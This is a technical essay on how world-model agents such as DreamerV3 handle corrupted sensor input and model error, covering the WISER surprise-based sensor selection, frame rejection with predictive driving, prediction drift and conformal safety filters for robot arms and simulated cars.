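$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = H[q,p] - H[q]$$

The divergence is $H[q,p] - H[q]$. The cross-entropy, $H[q,p]$, is large when the posterior lies where the prior gave little probability. The entropy of the posterior, $H[q]$, is large when the posterior is vague. An agent that minimises the divergence therefore partly favours vague posteriors. For the two readings of 1.5, the difference in entropy accounts for about 70% of the gap in surprise. Mazzaglia and colleagues instead use the divergence as a reward, which sends a curious agent towards observations it will learn from.

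Engineers who choose where to point their sensors also want a large divergence between prior and posterior. *Information-Driven Search and Track of Novel Space Objects* (2024) rewards sensor actions for the divergence they are expected to produce, and *Efficient Sensor Management for Multitarget Tracking in Passive Sensor Networks* (2020) picks sensors from a large network in a similar way. Both methods choose before the readings arrive, so a large divergence indicates an informative sensor. WISER chooses afterwards, when a large divergence could also come from a corrupted sensor.

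If the sensors work and the model is right, the average Bayesian surprise of a subset equals the mutual information between that subset and the hidden state:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}[q(z_t \mid h_t, S)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)]\big] = I(z_t; S \mid h_t)$$

Adding a sensor cannot lower this average, so when nothing is wrong, the objective tends to select the subset with the least information about the state.

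Surprisal would rank the first pair correctly, at 1.99 nats for the precise sensor and 2.22 for the vague one, because a vague sensor spreads its probability over many possible readings. But surprisal depends on the units and size of each observation, so a lidar scan's surprisal can't be compared with a camera image's. Bayesian surprise avoids this problem by measuring how much each sensor changes the belief about the same hidden state, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

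A simple fix would be to compare each subset's surprise with its own normal value, as the Crossmodal Compensation Model already does with reconstruction errors. In the Gaussian example, the average surprise is 1.20 nats for the precise sensor and 0.05 for the vague one. A sensor's surprise is then $(d^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations above its own average, so the fixed rule is the same as the Kalman gate. It accepts both readings of 1.5 and rejects the vague reading of 12.

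WISER may still have chosen well in its tests, because a corrupted sensor that gives a confident wrong reading causes far more surprise than a clean one. If a second precise sensor returned 6 in the example, its surprise would be 15.6 nats, and the objective would correctly rank every sensor in the table above it. The CARLA maps also overlap so much that the agent may lose little by dropping a clean one. The bias matters more when the remaining sensors differ widely in how much they show.

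### Can blanking everything win?

In the exact model, no subset of sensors can have lower surprise than the empty subset, because without any observation the posterior equals the prior and surprise is zero. Step 3 of the printed algorithm includes the empty subset as a candidate, and an agent that chose it at every step would drive without any sensor input.

Critics have raised the same objection to the free-energy principle, a theory in neuroscience that living things act to minimise surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a discussion of the book of the same name on this theory, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's version of the objection, that a creature that wanted to avoid surprise would stay in a dark room. The usual reply, given in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), is that surprise depends on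 what the creature expects, and most creatures would find being shut in the dark very surprising.

An ordinary DreamerV3 has the same protection, because blank sensors are unlike anything in its training. Dropout training deliberately removes most of that protection, but it never blanks all the sensors at once, so a completely blank input may still be surprising.

Even that may not hold in CARLA. Zollicoffer and colleagues use settings from a toolkit called CarDreamer, whose documentation, *Tasks and Configurations*, describes the collision sensor as a single number that is zero unless the car has hit something. The selection algorithm also blanks sensors by setting them to zero, so during ordinary driving, an input with only the collision sensor left is identical to one with every sensor blanked. If training also uses zeros and treats the collision sensor like the other six, it is the only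 sensor left in about 2% of training steps, and the model has been trained on entirely blank inputs.

A depth limit below seven removes the fully blanked candidate from step 3. But step 1 still scores each sensor alone, including the collision sensor, so the limit doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps a sensor that shows the road. WISER's scores suggest that it rarely drove without one in the tests, since it would be hard to stop at signs and follow traffic that way for long. That would be due to what the network happened to learn rather than to the objective.

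Zollicoffer and colleagues mention in a footnote that a user can name required sensors, which the agent must always keep. This would rule out an empty set, although the printed algorithm includes only the depth limit. However, if a required sensor fails, the agent must still keep it.

### When the surprise is a real hazard

Suppose another car swerves into the agent's lane. The front camera, the lidar and the maps that show vehicles all reveal the swerve, which the model didn't predict. The waypoint map shows only the planned route, and the collision sensor reads zero until the crash. Under WISER's objective, the agent would therefore keep the waypoint map and the collision sensor.

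Under minimum surprise, the more sensors agree on a reading that contradicts the world model, the more likely the group is to be dropped. For the robot that expects a wall at 10 m, a reading of 14 m has a Bayesian surprise of 5.5 nats. If a second, identical rangefinder also returns 14 m, the surprise of the pair is about 7.0 nats, because two readings move and narrow the belief more than one does. ECMWF's Huber norm, by contrast, lets several barometers that agree overcome a wrong forecast.

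The error can also sustain itself. If the agent keeps only the waypoint map, its belief stays close to its prediction of a clear lane, so it predicts a clear lane again and the camera remains surprising. French barometer readings kept failing the first-guess check during storm Martin for the same reason.

On real roads, surprise is often a sign that a driver needs to act. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* applied several measures of surprise to recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, including one in which a car cut in suddenly and another in which a car braked hard halfway through a right turn. In both, the driver behind had to react, and the paper proposes using such peaks in surprise to find traffic conflicts. Its own measure, Antithesis, responds only when an outcome that had seemed unlikely becomes more likely. Using Antithesis would probably remove the penalty on a precise sensor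 that confirms the prediction, but a swerving car would still score high.

Making the front camera a required sensor would keep the swerving car in view. A rule to slow down when several kinds of sensor are surprising at once would also help, since one fault is unlikely to make a camera and a lidar report the same false car. WISER has no such rule, and its main tests corrupted the sensors without adding hazards the agent had never encountered.

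Zollicoffer and colleagues give one example with an unfamiliar hazard, such as an accident or a blocked road. With no special response, the agent failed every time. When the experimenters required it to respond, for instance by pulling over, it still failed 63% of the time, because the strange observations disrupted the hidden state it needed to steer. Adding surprise filtering cut the failure rate to 8%. Filtering helped the agent carry out the manoeuvre, but the experimenters gave the order to begin it.

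## Simulated driving with one camera: acting on predictions when a frame is rejected

An agent with seven sensors can ignore those with surprising readings and drive using the rest, but an agent with a single camera has only its world model's prediction to act on when it rejects a frame. Zollicoffer and colleagues built a second version of WISER for single-camera agents. It repairs mildly damaged frames, rejects ruined ones, and lets DreamerV3 drive using its own predictions until a usable frame arrives.

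### Three kinds of frame

The method sorts frames into three classes. The agent uses a clean frame as it is. A lightly corrupted frame still shows the scene, so the agent uses a repaired version. The agent ignores a heavily corrupted frame because it shows too little to repair.

To classify a frame, the method computes a rejection score, which is the average reconstruction error over the frame's $N$ pixel values:

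$$M(o_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|o_t^{(i)} - \hat{o}_t^{(i)}\big|, \qquad \hat{o}_t = \mathbb{E}_{p(o_t \mid h_0, z_t)}[o_t]$$

Here $\hat{o}_t$ is the image the decoder redraws when the model is given the empty history $h_0$ instead of the real one. If the score is below a threshold, the frame counts as clean. Otherwise the model redraws the frame with its real history and treats the result as a denoised version. It then checks this version and either accepts it or rejects the frame.

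The threshold is five standard deviations above the average error in normal driving. If the errors were Gaussian, a clean frame would exceed it about once in 3.5 million frames, or once every four days at ten frames a second. Without that assumption, we can guarantee only that no more than one clean frame in 26 exceeds it. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not report how many clean frames the method rejects.

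The second check is probably weaker than the first. A decoder trained on road scenes tends to output a road scene whatever its input, so a denoised image can look normal but show the other cars in the wrong places.

### Familiar is not the same as expected

Because the score uses an empty history, it measures only whether a frame looks like the training data. Bayesian surprise, which WISER uses to choose among several sensors, measures whether the agent had any reason to expect that frame at that moment.

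Suppose the camera has been failing for twenty frames, and the agent's predictions have put the car at a junction that is still 10 m ahead. The camera then recovers and shows an ordinary stretch of road. The reconstruction error is low, so the agent accepts the frame and learns where it is. Bayesian surprise would be high because the frame contradicts the prediction, so a gate based on it might reject the frame and leave the agent with an even worse prediction for the next one. Observations that would have corrected the forecasts of storm Martin were rejected in much the same way. With the empty-history score, a drifting prediction cannot cause the first check to reject a good frame.

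However, a false frame passes if it looks familiar, such as a frozen image of an empty road or an image of the familiar garage shown while the car is on an open road. The single-camera tests in CARLA did not include frozen or delayed frames, although the tests with several sensors did.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, measured how badly both scores can miss a change of this sort. They trained agents in a first-person maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room, which had familiar walls in an unfamiliar layout. DreamerV3's reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.06 for detecting the new room, meaning that a frame from the new room had a lower error than a familiar frame 94% of the time. The KL divergence between posterior and prior did little better, at 0.24. Wen and colleagues don't mention using an empty history, so WISER's score might give a somewhat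 different AUROC.

Missing such changes is partly an advantage for a driving agent. A car that swerves into the lane looks like the cars in the training data, so the agent accepts the frame and sees the swerve. But an overturned lorry may look unlike anything in the training data, so the agent could reject an accurate picture of it.

### What happens to the history

In normal operation, which the paper calls ground-truth mode, each accepted frame corrects the hidden state. When the agent rejects a frame, it keeps its history and enters predictive mode. It takes the next state from the prior, the policy acts on that state, and both the state and the action feed into the history for the next prediction. This continues until a frame passes one of the checks, and the method sets no limit on how long that can take.

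When a frame passes, the agent performs what Zollicoffer and colleagues call a context reset. They describe this only in general terms, as realigning the hidden state so that the accepted frame and the predicted trajectory are consistent. The reset is needed because the history now contains a run of predictions that may be wrong, which would otherwise distort how the model interprets the new frame.

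An agent that empties its whole history at a reset has to work out every speed again, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. A reset also makes a familiar-looking false frame more dangerous. If the garage appears after several rejected frames, the agent may replace a roughly correct belief about the road with one based on that frame.

### Driving with corrupted frames

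Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on the same three CARLA tasks, with one image per step. Their example images show an overhead map of the road instead of the view through a windscreen. They varied the strength of the corruption and the proportion of frames they corrupted. Besides Gaussian noise, glare and jitter, they used chromatic aberration, which shifts the colour channels apart, and occlusion, which masks random parts of the image.

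They compared the method with the unmodified DreamerV3 agent, median filtering and HRSSM. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. HRSSM is a hybrid recurrent state-space model designed to represent what matters for the task and suppress noise.

On the four-lane road, the rejecting agent scored highest under every type of noise. As the noise increased, the other methods' scores became increasingly negative, but the rejecting agent's did not. Zollicoffer and colleagues report the same ranking for the stop sign and the right turn. They present these results as three-dimensional plots, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

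For all the methods, corrupting more frames generally did more harm than corrupting each frame more strongly. This makes sense for an agent that ignores bad frames, since an ignored frame does no damage however corrupted it is. But when more frames are bad, the agent has to drive for longer between good ones. If each frame has an independent 75% chance of corruption, the average run of bad frames is four, and only 2% of runs last 15 frames or more. At 87.5%, the average run is eight, and 15% of runs last that long. If the frames were corrupted independently, the tests mostly measured how well the agent copes with short gaps, which is much easier than coping with a failed camera.

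### Other ways to score and repair a frame

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two other rejection scores on the four-lane road. One was Bayesian surprise, and the other came from ResNet-18, an image classifier they trained on 200,000 observations with and without Gaussian noise. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the agent's score in each case.

| Corruption | Classifier, 75% of frames | Surprise, 75% of frames | Classifier, 87.5% of frames | Surprise, 87.5% of frames |
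|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 571.9 ± 223.6 | 241.7 ± 287.7 | 391.2 ± 191.4 | 164.1 ± 259.1 |
| Chromatic aberration | −188.4 ± 359.9 | 105.5 ± 191.3 | −439.1 ± 421.7 | −18.1 ± 250.1 |
| Jitter | −466.1 ± 474.7 | 71.7 ± 194.9 | −1237.0 ± 638.3 | 39.2 ± 104.4 |
| Glare | −578.1 ± 633.9 | 100.4 ± 130.7 | −717.2 ± 622.4 | 55.1 ± 96.9 |
| Occlusion | 483.5 ± 285.9 | 275.6 ± 332.8 | 228.6 ± 199.5 | 257.5 ± 281.4 |

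The classifier did far better than surprise on the noise it had trained on, and far worse on glare and jitter. It had learned to detect grain, so it probably accepted the glare frames, which are uniformly white and have none. It is less clear why it did well on occlusion. The masked patches may have resembled noise, or accepting a partly blocked image may do the agent little harm.

The classifier averaged −35 across the five types at 75%, while surprise averaged 159. An engineer who knows exactly how a camera will fail should probably train a classifier for that fault. Surprise is safer when the fault is unknown, because it doesn't need examples of the fault.

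The scores behind these averages vary widely. At 75%, the standard deviation for surprise is larger than the average for every type of corruption, so a fair number of runs probably scored below zero. Even under glare, the classifier's deficit of 678 points is only slightly larger than its standard deviation.

The table also leaves out the default score, which is the reconstruction error with an empty history, so it doesn't show how much the agent gains from ignoring the history. Bayesian surprise may have lost points by rejecting good frames after the prediction had drifted, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other causes.

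In a second comparison, Zollicoffer and colleagues kept the default rejection score and changed the denoiser, either blending the frame with the model's predicted image or using Restormer, an existing neural network for restoring images. Blending scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, though always by less than one standard deviation. Its biggest lead was under glare, where it scored 466.4 against 308.8 at the lower intensity and 448.2 against 256.6 at the higher one. A restoration network has almost nothing to restore in a white frame, whereas the model's prediction still contains a road. But if the prediction has drifted, blending puts the prediction's errors into an image that the agent treats as an observation.

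### Pulling over

Zollicoffer and colleagues use predictions to keep the agent's hidden state stable long enough for it to do something cautious, such as pulling over, and don't expect it to drive on them indefinitely. In their test with an unfamiliar hazard, such as an accident or a blocked road, filtering raised the agent's score and cut its failure rate.

| Condition | Failure rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
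| No special response | 100% | 72.17 ± 46.32 |
| Required response | 63.29% | 266.07 ± 270.85 |
| Required response with filtering | 7.69% | 390.19 ± 134.43 |

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so a failure rate of 7.69% could mean one failure in 13 or six in 78.

The experimenters told the agent when to respond, but a run of rejected frames could also trigger the response. The frames might come from a broken camera or from a working camera pointed at a crash, and slowing down is sensible in both cases. The agent would still have to steer to the side of the road using predictions that may be wrong.

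### How predictions drift

In predictive mode the model bases each prediction on the one before. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists geometry, velocity and the timing of contacts among the small errors that build up this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how fast the total can grow. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the error is at most

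$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

If each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon = 1$ cm and multiplies earlier errors by at most $L = 1.1$, the total error is at most 32 cm after 15 steps and 11.6 m after 50. If $L$ is 0.9, so that each step shrinks earlier errors, the total never exceeds 10 cm. A model with a small error per step can therefore still predict poorly over many steps.

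The formula gives only an upper limit, and a learned model's predictions can be wrong but still look plausible. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) had recurrent state-space models predict 50 steps without observations on four simulated control tasks, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's. The error grew over the rollout, but disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors did not rise with it. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high and soon fell to its level in familiar states.

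Berger and colleagues attribute this to the predictions drifting back towards situations that were common in training, where the predictors agree with one another, though they present their evidence for the drift itself as qualitative. The models also overestimated the rewards. A car in predictive mode might similarly predict ordinary traffic with growing confidence, whatever was on the road. Ensemble disagreement would then be a poor guide to when the car should stop relying on its predictions.

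Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) found in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that a world model can also miss a change in how slippery the ground is. They varied the friction under a simulated DreamerV3 walker, gave the world model five observations, and let it predict 64 steps. The real walker's reward fell from about 650 at moderate friction to about 200 on the most slippery ground, but the imagined walker's motion did not measurably change with friction. Five observations cover less than one stride, so they may not have shown the model that the ground was slippery. A car whose camera fails just as it reaches ice would have the same problem.

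### Hazards that appear after the last good frame

In predictive mode, even a perfect model of traffic can estimate the chance that someone will step into the road but can't detect that someone has. If a child steps out just after the last accepted frame, the agent's history and predictions are exactly the same as if the child had stayed on the pavement. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a car travels 21 m during fifteen rejected frames.

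In an example from Crafter, Wen and colleagues fed the same sequence of actions to the real game and to a world model that was predicting without observations. Lava appeared in the real game from the second step but never appeared in the predictions.

### How long should predictive mode last?

Wen and colleagues designed their model, LucidWM, to estimate how far the agent can trust a series of predictions. An ordinary DreamerV3 mixes a fixed 1% of uniform randomness into every prediction. By their calculation, this amounts to treating every situation as if the model had already seen it 198 times. LucidWM instead estimates an amount of evidence $S$ for each combination of state and action, and computes a doubt $u$ from it:

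$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}, \qquad C_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1-u_k}{1-\varepsilon}$$

$W$ is a constant, set to 2 for DreamerV3, and $\varepsilon$ is the 1%, which is also the lowest possible value of $u$. With a simple table of counts, the doubt would be 0.2 after eight past examples and 1 after none. A neural network has no such table, so training pushes $S$ towards zero wherever the data does not support it.

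$C_n$ is the trust that remains after $n$ predicted steps. Two steps with a doubt of 0.4 each reduce it to 0.37, and later steps through familiar states don't restore it. This avoids the problem described in *Biased Dreams*, where disagreement fell again once the predictions had drifted back to familiar states.

Wen and colleagues tested the doubt measure with 48 rollouts of 40 random actions each on a simulated walker. The predictions of LucidWM and the ordinary model drifted equally far from anything in their experience. LucidWM's median doubt passed the 95th percentile of its normal values within ten steps, but the same measure did not change on the ordinary model.

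In the lava example, trust had fallen to 0.16 by the sixth step, compared with a median of 0.42 for rollouts that began in calm scenes. The agent probably started in a less familiar place. The lava can't have caused the drop, because the model never received an image of the lava. An agent can therefore use low trust as a sign that its predictions are poorly supported, but trust would not fall if a child stepped out on a familiar street.

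Doubt and trust were also useful in other tests. LucidWM's doubt rose above its alarm level before each of 20 falls by a simulated cheetah, a median of four steps ahead. In a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned back when doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362, though this result comes from a single pair of runs. In Crafter, using trust to choose among imagined futures cut deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, a fairly small gain. Wen and colleagues did not test trust as a rule for ending predictive mode.

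A simple limit on the number of imagined steps might provide much of the benefit of using trust. Wen and colleagues imagined 15 steps from each of 480 real states and discarded the least trusted fifth of the steps. On three tasks, discarding the deepest steps instead removed about as much error. When they compared only steps at the same depth, so that depth could not help, discarding the least trusted steps still removed up to 23% of the error. An agent could therefore use a fixed limit and stop earlier if trust falls unusually fast.

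The evidence on where to set that limit comes from quite different systems. WISER's policy learned from imagined rollouts of 15 steps, so a longer blind period goes beyond its training. When Schäfer and colleagues trained a policy on 64-step rollouts, its reward settled at about 400, compared with 955 for 15 steps, although they don't claim that the longer rollouts caused the drop. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that planned five steps at a time towards a distant goal. New observations raised its success rate only from 23% to 30%, mainly because the goal lay beyond the steps it imagined.

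A step lasts 25 milliseconds for the walker and might last a tenth of a second for a car, so these numbers don't give a time limit for driving. Fifteen steps, the length of the sequences WISER's policy was trained on, is a reasonable first limit, but engineers would have to test it on the vehicle.

Jiang and colleagues already limit their robots' use of predictions. When the wider cameras fail, their system stops using the world model's views after a set number of steps, or sooner if another check fails. When every camera fails, it doesn't use the world model, because no working camera remains to check the predictions. Instead, it shifts the last image along its recent direction of motion, and stops doing this once the robot has moved too far. A car whose only camera has failed also has nothing to check its predictions against. It should start slowing at the first few rejected frames, since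 at 20 km/h it would travel 8 m over those fifteen frames instead of 21.

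## Robot safety filters: treating the mismatch as the model's error

A robot with working cameras can treat a mismatch between its world model's prediction and its observation as evidence that the model is wrong, whereas a car whose only camera has failed has to rely on its model. Cao and Bansal (2026) built a safety system on this idea in *When World Models Lie*. The system treats the observation as correct, allows for a similar error in the model's next prediction, and acts as if the most dangerous state within that distance of the prediction were the real one.

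### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces it if it could lead to a failure, such as knocking over a vase. The robot has a task policy, which does the job, and a safety policy, which only tries to avoid failure. The filter chooses between them with a value function $V$:

$$V(z_t) = \min\Big\{\,l(z_t),\ \max_{a} V(z_{t+1})\Big\}$$

Here $l$ is the safety margin in the current state, and it is negative once the robot has failed. $V$ is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, the filter allows the task policy's action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

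Suppose a robot driving towards a wall needs 1.2 m to stop, and its safety filter has a threshold of 0.2 m. If the next action would leave the robot 2 m from the wall, the value is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 m. This is above the threshold, so the filter allows the action.

Cao and Bansal's filter learns the margin from recordings labelled safe or failed, and learns $V$ from futures generated by the world model. Any error in the world model can therefore carry over into $V$. For example, a world model with no wet floors in its training data will underestimate the stopping distance on them, so the filter will brake too late.

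### From prediction error to the worst plausible state

After each observation, the filter measures the distance between the hidden state that the model predicted, $\hat z_t$, and the one it infers with the help of the observation, $z_t$:

$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|_2$$

The two states come from the prior and the posterior, so this score compares the same beliefs as Bayesian surprise. WISER uses a large gap as a reason to drop a sensor, while Cao and Bansal use it as a reason to doubt the model's next prediction. Their filter turns recent errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$ and treats every state within that radius of the next prediction as plausible:

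$$\mathcal{U}_{t+1} = \big\{z : \|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|_2 \le \min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})\big\}$$

It then searches this set for the state with the lowest value and judges the proposed action by that state. In the wall example, if recent errors set the radius to 0.1 m, the worst state is 1.9 m from the wall and has a value of 0.7 m, so the robot drives on. If the wheels start to slip and the radius grows to 0.7 m, the worst state is 1.3 m from the wall and has a value of 0.1 m, so the robot brakes.

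The cap $q_{\max}$, which comes from earlier recordings, limits how far the search can go into hidden states that correspond to nothing real. The radius also starts at the cap, so the robot is most cautious at the beginning, when it has made the fewest observations.

The search compensates for a bad model only roughly, because it changes the state and keeps the same $V$. If the wet floor lengthens the stopping distance to 1.8 m, the robot's true value at 2 m is 0.2 m. The filter approximates this by evaluating $V$ as if the robot were nearer the wall, but the result is not guaranteed to equal 0.2 m.

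### Adaptive conformal inference

To set the radius, Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data whose behaviour changes over time, such as stock prices. The user picks a target miss rate $\alpha$, where a miss is an error larger than the radius. The method keeps a running parameter $\alpha_t$ and sets the radius so that roughly a share $\alpha_t$ of past errors exceed it. After each observation it updates the parameter:

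$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

The term $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. Cao and Bansal use a target of 0.2 and a step size $\lambda$ of 0.05. If the parameter starts at 0.20, a miss lowers it to 0.20 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1), or 0.16, so the radius moves from about the 80th percentile of past errors to the 84th. A hit raises it to 0.21, which makes the radius slightly smaller. Four hits cancel one miss, so the parameter holds steady when one step in five is a miss.

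Five misses in a row take the parameter from 0.20 to zero. The radius then becomes infinite, so the cap applies. This matters after a long calm period, when a few large new errors hardly move the percentiles. At 15 steps a second, the robot can need a third of a second to become fully cautious. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used for stocks, the same change would take fifty misses. But they warn that a large step size makes the parameter volatile, so the method can swing between sets that are too small and sets that are too large.

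### What the guarantee promises

Gibbs and Candès proved that the share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of data. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the share over $T$ steps differs from the 20% target by at most $17/T$. It could be as high as 37% after 100 steps, which take about seven seconds, but it can't exceed 21.7% after 1,000 steps.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The misses could therefore all fall in the last second before a collision.

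The cap weakens the guarantee further, because an error can now exceed the cap even when the uncapped radius would have covered it. Cao and Bansal prove a combined bound:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\text{share of misses} \le \alpha + \alpha_{\mathrm{traj}} + \tfrac{17}{T}\Big) \ge 1-\alpha_{\mathrm{cal}}$$

The two extra settings come from calibrating the cap. For the simulated arm, the bound holds with at least 95% probability and allows misses on up to 30% of steps in a long run. For the real arm, it holds with at least 75% probability and allows up to 45%, and in a run of 100 steps it allows up to 62%.

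This bound also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new run could swap places with any calibration run without changing the probabilities. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter itself can break this assumption by making recovery movements that never appeared in the calibration runs. A slippery floor or delayed camera images would break it too, so the guarantee is least secure in the conditions that the filter exists to handle. The guarantee covers only the distance between predicted and inferred states. It does not bound the number of collisions or ensure that the inferred state is correct.

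### Ensemble disagreement

UNISafe, one of the rival filters in Cao and Bansal's tests, estimates the model's uncertainty before the robot moves. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train five small networks to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the proposed action. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Their predictions tend to differ more where the training data was scarce.

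The score should measure epistemic uncertainty and ignore the aleatoric kind, so each network predicts a variance as well as a mean. UNISafe then compares the spread of the pooled predictions with the average spread of the individual ones:

$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k)$$

Here $\hat f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ is the Rényi entropy, a measure of spread. Suppose one network predicts that a pushed block will stop at 0 cm and another predicts 4 cm. If both predictions have a standard deviation of 1 cm, the disagreement is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two such networks. If both have a standard deviation of 5 cm, the disagreement falls to 0.08 because the predictions mostly overlap.

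UNISafe treats disagreement above a threshold as a failure, like a toppled tower, and the value function learns to avoid both. To set the threshold in simulation, Seo and colleagues found the level that 5% of steps exceeded in each held-out recording, then chose a threshold that was higher than about 95% of those levels. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't measure how many unfamiliar situations the filter will catch.

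In one simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. With a filter that covered only the recorded kinds of failure, 30% of runs failed, and UNISafe reduced this to 20%. UNISafe also reduced failures on a real arm that replayed 50 runs in which a Jenga tower had collapsed.

### The slippery road

Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the disagreement scores showed no noticeable difference between the zone and the road around it.

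The networks agreed because they received a familiar position and steering command, and all of them had learned the same normal speed. Their disagreement depends only on the state and the action, so it can't reflect a change that appears only in the outcome. But the prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, so the radius grew, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

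The test isn't entirely fair, since Seo and colleagues state that their method assumes no unknown disturbances during operation. It is also a case study and includes no failure rates. But the reason for the ensemble's confidence applies beyond this test, and more networks trained on the same dry road would be just as confident.

Another rival, ACoFi, does respond to errors after they occur, but to errors in the safety estimate. Once the next observation arrives, it measures how much it overestimated an action's safety (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*). On the slippery road, this score stayed at zero for several steps and the car crashed. The value function had learned from the same wrong model, so its successive estimates agreed with each other. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the value function accompany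 changes in real safety, which was not true in this case.

### Doubt before the action, error after it

Disagreement is still the only one of these signals that can warn of trouble before a prediction goes wrong. If a push in an unfamiliar direction would bring down a Jenga tower, UNISafe can block it, while a filter that relies on prediction error may not detect a large error until the blocks are falling. Prediction error helps when there is time between the first sign of trouble and the failure, as there was between the edge of the slippery zone and the obstacle.

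A robot could use both disagreement and error, just as a game-playing agent could use earlier disagreement to tell an unfamiliar door from a broken one. High disagreement followed by a small error would suggest that the situation was new but the model still predicted it accurately. Cao and Bansal compared the two signals but did not combine them.

Disagreement can also mislead even when the world has not changed. In the rollouts that Berger and colleagues studied, disagreement fell as imagined futures drifted back towards familiar states, even though their errors kept growing. They compared this with a model that predicted a simulated robot's joint positions and speeds directly, without a hidden state learned from images. When that model started somewhere unfamiliar, its predictions became unstable, but its uncertainty stayed high, which could at least serve as a warning. Berger and colleagues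 suspect the cause is how recurrent state-space models learn their hidden states. If so, a better measure of uncertainty would not be enough to fix the problem.

A safety filter is exposed to this problem mainly during training. Seo and colleagues train UNISafe's value function on imagined futures of up to 30 steps. In one example, a car drives into a hazard that was absent from the training data, and the model then predicts that the car jumps to a safe place. A value function trained on this future as if it were accurate would learn that the hazard is harmless. UNISafe guards against this by scoring each transition instead of the resulting state, since the place where the car lands looks normal. In a test with a simulated car, scoring only the states gave a balanced accuracy of 0.77 for recognising unsafe situations, compared with 0.94 for UNISafe's disagreement score.

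That works if the networks disagree at the moment of the jump, but they may not if the drift is gradual, because every step may look familiar. While the robot is running, UNISafe checks only one step ahead from a state that an observation has just corrected. Berger and colleagues found disagreement more informative over such short distances.

### A vase and a tomato

In Cao and Bansal's simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained its world model on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of them failures. They first tested the filters without changing anything. Their own filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others.

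They then created mismatches. In some runs, each model step represented 0.05 or 0.2 seconds instead of the usual 0.1, and in others the observations arrived two or four steps late. Their filter now had the highest success rate, and far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter that didn't adapt. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it often left the task unfinished because its disagreement kept crossing the threshold and the safety policy took over each time, stalling the arm.

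The ensemble underestimated uncertainty on the slippery road but overestimated it at the shelf. Cao and Bansal suggest that handling objects involves more varied movements and contacts than driving the simulated car, so the networks' predictions differ more.

The hardware test used a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 40 recordings, 20 that had ended in failure and 20 that had succeeded, with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. They counted a run as a failure only if the tomato landed outside the bin, so keeping it in the pan did not count as one.

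In familiar conditions, every filter prevented a good number of failures. In the second condition, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. ACoFi and the filter without adaptation prevented few of these failures. Cao and Bansal's filter prevented many because it responded to the prediction errors it observed and handed over to the safety policy before the tomato left the pan. UNISafe also prevented many, because its networks disagreed about such an unusual action. UNISafe didn't stall here, but the arm was replaying fixed commands, so the test is weak evidence of whether it would have finished the job by itself.

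### When the observations are late

In the third condition, observations reached the world model ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second. The model represented the motion of the arm and the tomato as accurately as before, and the fault was entirely in the sensor stream. A filter that attributes every mismatch to model error is therefore wrong here. Yet Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many of the failing runs, twice as many as the best rival. UNISafe responded weakly, probably because an old image of the arm is still familiar. WISER also did steadily worse as latency increased.

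The filter succeeded because the delayed images made its predictions fail. The model predicted the effect of the latest command, but the next image showed the effect of a much earlier one. In the run that Cao and Bansal describe in detail, the prediction error was high throughout and rose sharply as the dustpan tilted. The filter widened its set of plausible states, found one in which the tomato fell outside the bin, and handed control to the safety policy.

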